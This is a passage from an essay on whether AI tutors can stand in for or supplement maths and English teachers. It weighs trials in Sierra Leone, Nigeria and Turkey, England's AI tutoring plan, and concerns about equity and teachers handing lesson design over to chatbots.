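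Tracy Vaillancourt, who worked on the Canadian survey, recommends an open, non-judgmental conversation. The most useful thing to find out is whether the pupil has someone else to talk to. If she chats to the tutor and also confides in a friend, there is probably little to worry about. If she used to talk to her sister and has stopped, the tutor may have taken her sister's place or the sisters may have fallen out, and the teacher will have to ask which.

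## Whether an AI tutor may stand in for a teacher

A school can ask a teacher to talk to a lonely pupil only if it has enough teachers. Suppose Hannah's school advertises for a maths teacher all year and nobody qualified applies. Her class has a cover supervisor, who keeps order and hands out worksheets but can't explain the maths. The head could merge two classes into one of sixty, ask a PE teacher to learn algebra a week ahead of the pupils, or give the class an AI tutor.

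Many schools have to make choices like this. *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher* (Korchevskyi, 2026) cites a prediction by UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, that the world will need another 44 million teachers by 2030. *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reports a study in which human teachers did better than AI tutors. That finding matters a great deal to a school that can choose between the two, but Hannah's head teacher has to compare the AI tutor with a worksheet.

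The head has to decide whether to use the tutor this year and whether to keep looking for a teacher. The second decision is easy to miss, because if the tutor works tolerably well, the school may quietly stop advertising the post.

### What a chatbot can't give a pupil

The usual objection to replacing teachers is that teaching depends on a relationship. Put as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

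1. Children work partly because someone whose opinion they value expects them to.
2. An expectation has this force only if the person who holds it can be proud or disappointed.
3. A chatbot can be neither.
4. So a chatbot can't give children this reason to work.

Dmytro Korchevskyi, who founded a network of schools in Ukraine, supports the first step with a story about a young man who looked homeless and came to one of his computing schools, offering to do any job to pay for a course. He finished the course, later taught at the school, and credited the teachers who had believed in him. But someone who works to pay his own fees is already unusually determined, so we can't tell from the story how he would have done with software.

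Better evidence comes from an experiment in the 1960s, in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a Californian elementary school that certain children, in fact picked at random, were about to make rapid progress. Some of those children, mostly the youngest, then gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. Later researchers disputed the size of the effect and generally found smaller ones. Teachers' expectations therefore seem to matter, though less than the experiment suggested, and low expectations can presumably do harm in the same way.

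The second step is harder to defend. When Hannah's teacher writes "I know you can do better than this", she has seen Hannah do better and will see her again on Thursday. A chatbot can write the same sentence but loses nothing if Hannah ignores it. She might still work harder after reading it, just as people go for a run to avoid breaking a streak on an app. But if she does so because she thinks the chatbot cares, the school is relying on a false belief that it shouldn't encourage in a child. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what schools can honestly offer than as a prediction about what will motivate children.

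Even if all four steps are right, a chatbot may still be able to explain brackets, and the person who expects something of Hannah may not need to know algebra. A cover supervisor, a football coach or a grandmother can be proud of her. A school without a maths teacher could therefore split the job, with the AI tutor explaining the algebra and an adult expecting Hannah to do it. Susannah Hardyman, who runs the education charity Impetus, supports something similar. She told Schools Week, an English education newspaper, that AI could spread some of the benefits of tutoring if people were there to keep pupils engaged and build trust (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*).

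Splitting the job between an AI tutor and an adult has a drawback when the adult doesn't know the subject. An adult who can't do algebra can praise Hannah for finishing, but can't notice that she found a neater method than the one in the book. Children can usually tell whether someone praising them understands their work or is just being kind.

### When indifference helps

A fifteen-year-old who never learned to subtract negative numbers may find it very hard to tell her teacher, because the teacher might be disappointed and the rest of the class might hear. A chatbot doesn't sigh or compare her with her older brother. It is easy to ask for help because it has no stake in her, which proponents of the relationship argument count against it.

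A chatbot's indifference can also protect a pupil whose teacher has underestimated her, since a chatbot with no record of her starts each conversation afresh. This doesn't make chatbots fair. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, has covered research in which AI gave Black students more praise and less criticism, according to a headline linked from *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026).

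With an AI tutor, Hannah can ask a foolish question without anyone minding, but nobody minds if she closes the laptop either. Pupils who want to learn but are ashamed of what they don't know gain most from such a tutor, and those who would rather not learn gain least. Most American pupils in trials of these tutors made little use of them. In an ordinary school, Hannah can ask the chatbot her embarrassing question on Wednesday and show her teacher a solved equation on Friday. A school without a teacher can offer only the chatbot, unless another adult takes an interest in her work.

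### Forty-eight classes in Sierra Leone

The best evidence from a country short of qualified teachers comes from a trial that Google ran in autumn 2025 with Fab AI, an educational technology organisation. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the trial covered 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to spend half their maths lessons on Guided Learning, Gemini's teaching mode, for eight weeks. The other classes carried on as usual.

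A teacher ran these lessons. The teacher prepared a starting prompt, introduced the topic, put students in pairs at a shared screen and walked round helping them, then led a discussion and summed up. One student typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles in the next lesson. Each school also had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed faults.

Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.258 SD more than in the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google equates this eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress. That implies a typical year in poorer countries adds only 0.15 to 0.21 SD, so the comparison partly reflects how little students there usually learn.

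Stronger students gained far more. Based on Google's estimates, a student who began at about the average gained 0.25 SD, compared with about 0.45 for one who began 1 SD above it and 0.06 for one who began 1 SD below. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 students did slightly worse with Gemini, by 0.08 SD. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so a few unusual ones could have produced that loss. Still, a school planning to use the tutor with its youngest pupils shouldn't expect the average gain.

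Teachers in the follow-up discussions said the work was hard. Many students read poorly, and one teacher remembered them calling from every side, "Mister, please come and help me here." Nine teachers said students participated more actively than in ordinary lessons, perhaps because a pair can make a mistake without the whole class hearing. One lesson on the laws of indices continued in Krio, the country's common language, after Gemini offered to switch.

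### Twelve afternoons in Benin City

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of an after-school programme in Nigeria in the summer of 2024. The researchers invited first-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, from nine public schools in Benin City. About half were interested, and the researchers chose 657 of them at random for twelve 90-minute English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Students worked in pairs. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and walked round to keep them on task, using the researchers' session guides. The 671 students in the comparison group had no extra sessions.

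The programme raised English scores by 0.24 standard deviations (SD). The often-quoted figure of 0.31 SD is for the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, and six weeks of using a chatbot would naturally help students answer questions about chatbots. The gain of 0.21 SD on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's work, is more reassuring. Again, stronger students and those from better-off homes benefited most.

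Two things weaken the result. Only 64% of the chosen students and 50% of the others took the final test, so the groups may no longer have been alike, although the effect stayed positive under the researchers' cautious assumptions about the missing students. Much of the effect also came from one large school, without which the gain on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year would raise scores by between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations. This assumes that students would keep learning at the same rate all year, which no school should count on.

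### How much was the teacher's doing

Both trials changed several things at once. The table shows what the classes with AI received that the comparison groups did not.

| | Sierra Leone | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | Yes | Yes |
| Extra lesson time | No | Up to 18 hours |
| Specially planned lessons | Yes, by the teachers | Yes, by the researchers |
| Set routine of working in pairs at a screen | Yes | Yes |

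Extra time could explain part of the Nigerian gain. De Simone and colleagues doubt that it explains everything, since human tutoring has little effect in large groups, and they credit the chatbot and the teacher together. Extra time can't explain the gain in Sierra Leone, where Gemini replaced ordinary lessons. Better teachers probably can't either, because all the teachers had the same training and many taught both kinds of class. But a well-planned lesson with paired work and a closing discussion might have raised scores without a chatbot, and neither trial included a group that had such lessons without one.

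Google calls the teachers' contribution as essential as Gemini's. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, likewise says that AI helped "not by replacing teachers, but by augmenting their reach". That is probably right, but the trial didn't test it, because every class that used Gemini had a teacher. For the same reason, the 0.26 SD effect is not evidence for a tutor working alone.

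The closest thing to such evidence is a trial in Ghana that De Simone and colleagues mention. Students were given a phone for an hour a week to study maths alone with an AI tutor on a messaging app, and they gained 0.36 SD more than students without the tutor. That is encouraging for schools without teachers, but the students with the tutor again got extra practice as well.

The head teacher at Hannah's school needs a different trial. Some classes would use the AI tutor with a maths teacher, some would use it with an adult who doesn't know the subject, and some would have a maths teacher and the same lesson plan but no AI. If the classes with the non-specialist did nearly as well as those using the tutor with a maths teacher, a cover supervisor and a tutor would be a reasonable stopgap. If they did no better than a class with worksheets, the school would know that most of the benefit had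 come from the teacher.

### Teachers for the rich, software for the poor

In England in 2024–25, 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils got a strong pass in both English and maths, compared with 52.8% of other pupils. Richer families can also pay for private tutors. In January 2026 the government announced a plan to narrow the gap with AI tutors for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. In an April press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, it offered up to eight companies £300,000 each to develop tools for Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15). The companies were to test the tools in schools under teachers' supervision, and successful tools would be available nationally from 2027. By June the government had chosen six companies, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026).

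Supporters of such schemes can point to the cost of human tutoring. At $2,600 a year each, the price of a fairly cheap American programme, it would cost about $1.2 billion a year for 450,000 pupils. If the government won't spend that, refusing the software leaves poor children without tutoring while rich children keep their tutors. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, making things more equal, or keeping them from getting less equal, in a way that benefits nobody.

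Poor children already use chatbots. Korchevskyi cites a Pew Research Center survey in which one in five American teenagers from families earning under $30,000 a year did all or almost all of their homework with chatbots, compared with 7% of those from families earning $75,000 or more. For many poor children, a school tutor that makes them do some of the work would replace a chatbot that does it for them.

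Korchevskyi draws the opposite lesson, fearing that soon every child will have an AI tutor but only children whose parents can pay will have a human teacher. Molly Kingsley, who co-founded the campaign group SafeScreens, makes the same complaint about England's plan. She told GB News that the plan was "not equity but a false economy" and an experiment on disadvantaged children (*AI teachers set to be rolled out in British classrooms*). The Independent's *AI tutoring to be introduced across UK schools* quotes one union leader as saying that AI should "never replace face-to-face interaction".

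Tutors also fear that the tools will lack human oversight and put children at risk, Kenney (2026) reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. Their professional body also dislikes the focus on disadvantaged pupils and wants a smaller test first, according to Schools Week. Tutors may lose work to the software, but their worry about starting with disadvantaged pupils is fair, because a harmful tool would then harm the pupils with the least help at home.

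The government's case also rests on the wrong evidence. Its claim that tutoring can speed up learning by about five months is based on studies of tutoring by adults, as Chantler-Hicks points out. The Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that compiled the figure, describes the evidence on AI as "in its infancy".

Better evidence may come too late to guide the decision. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces three randomised trials for spring and summer 2027. The first will compare Google's Guided Learning with ordinary maths homework for Year 9 pupils in up to 51 schools. The second will compare guided chatbots, standard chatbots and no AI for science revision, and the third will test what pupils remember of a biology topic about three weeks later. The trials address the right questions, but the national tools are due in the same year, and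 the first two trials will use Google's and Microsoft's products rather than those of the six companies.

Even a tutor that helps everyone can widen the gap between rich and poor. In Sierra Leone, students who started well ahead pulled further away. Whether this is unfair depends on what the learning is for. A classmate's larger gain takes nothing from Hannah if she wants to understand equations, but it puts her at a disadvantage if they are competing for one place on an engineering course. Schooling serves both purposes, so it matters whether a scheme reaches every school or only the poorer ones. If the tool works, giving it only to disadvantaged pupils, which the tutors' body objects to, makes it more likely to narrow the gap.

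Some American schools already do without conventional teachers. At Alpha School, a private chain that began in Austin, Texas, children learn the core subjects from adaptive software for about two hours a day and spend their afternoons on projects. The adults, called "guides", coach and encourage the children but don't teach the core subjects. The Austin school has charged about $40,000 a year. Alpha's own figures show its pupils progressing very fast, but families who choose and can afford such a school differ from others in ways that would raise scores anyway.

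These parents are paying mostly for the adults. Their children get software as well as the attention of people who know them and expect things of them. In December 2024 Arizona approved Unbound Academy, a free online school on the same model, whose pupils study at home. Pennsylvania rejected a similar application a month later, partly because the model was untested. The division Korchevskyi fears could therefore appear among schools that all use AI, with poorer children getting only the software and richer children getting adults as well.

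The two sides disagree mainly about whether the tutor will add to a teacher or replace one. England's government says its tools will complement teaching, and a ministry could enforce this by requiring any school in the scheme to maintain its lesson hours with qualified teachers and publish them each year. A school like Hannah's, which has no maths teacher, could use the tutor with its cover supervisor while it continues to advertise for one. It could also pay a teacher from a neighbouring school to mark a short paper test each week and see the pupils who fail it. This would cost much less than a full-time teacher, though the neighbouring school may also be short of maths teachers.

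The American government has been less careful. In 2026 its Department of Education made AI, including AI tutors, a priority in awarding some school grants. According to Korchevskyi, when people warned that this would cut children's time with teachers, the department agreed that the human element mattered but left the priority's wording unchanged.

### Teachers who hand over the thinking

A school that keeps all its teachers can still lose some of their teaching if the teachers let software think for them. Alp Sungu, who had worked on the Turkish experiment in which students practised with a chatbot, tested this with Lira and Duckworth in a chain of private schools in Turkey in the spring of 2025. As they describe in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, they randomly gave some teachers an AI assistant and left the others to teach as usual. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and suited the national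 curriculum. The ten-week trial covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students.

In *Efficient ≠ Good*, the Dutch educational psychologist Paul Kirschner reports that students whose teachers had an AI assistant found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations (SD) lower, and the drop was larger where teachers had already been using AI heavily. Exam results didn't change on average, but among students of weaker teachers they fell by 0.129 SD, and confidence fell by 0.183 SD. Students of stronger teachers, he writes, suffered no reliable harm and may have gained slightly.

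The researchers called teachers weaker if their students had lower marks before the trial. Those marks may reflect the students more than the teachers, so the finding could also mean that generic lessons hurt struggling classes most. The trial was also limited because nobody watched the lessons or studied the materials, and because the comparison teachers could use other AI tools, as Barshay notes. Sungu thinks this access may have hidden some of the harm.

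The teachers' messages suggest how the harm came about. In about two-thirds of their conversations, teachers asked for finished materials, such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and the typical conversation contained only two requests. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revised what they got and weaker ones used it unchanged. He also thinks that lessons lost the teacher's own voice. The researchers call this a *principal-agent problem*, which arises when someone acts on another's behalf and the two have different interests. The teacher saves time but her students get a duller lesson, and the head teacher may never notice because the worksheet looks fine.

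Kirschner argues that choosing examples, foreseeing mistakes and deciding what comes next are the core of teaching, and that teachers lose the thinking behind these choices whether they hand them to a chatbot, a scripted textbook or a colleague. This seems too strong, because teachers in Nigeria worked from session guides that someone else had written, and their students learned more. But the people who wrote those guides had thought about the lessons, whereas perhaps nobody has thought about a worksheet that a teacher gets from a chatbot in two messages.

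The teachers in Sierra Leone described a better use. Thirteen of them prepared lessons with Gemini, and twelve said it had added to their own knowledge. One, who had always told children to "put a zero", learned that the zero is called a placeholder. Nobody measured whether their lessons improved, but a teacher who uses a chatbot to learn something new has more to bring to the class than one who uses it to avoid thinking about the class.

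The same risk applies when teachers set up an AI tutor. Hannah's teacher could ask a chatbot for the three most common mistakes with brackets and paste them into the tutor's instructions. The list would probably be sensible, but it wouldn't include the odd mistake six of her pupils made on Tuesday. She should look through their books first, write down what she finds, and then ask the chatbot for practice questions to match. A non-specialist covering the class can't judge those questions as well, so the school should provide materials that a maths teacher has checked.

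None of this is likely to save teachers much time. Sungu uses AI to make games and polls for his own university teaching. In FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, he says the first version looks great, but its examples and numbers often don't make sense, and he spends as long improving it as he would have spent without AI. If a head expects AI to save each teacher five hours a week and assigns them extra classes on that basis, they will have no time to do that checking.
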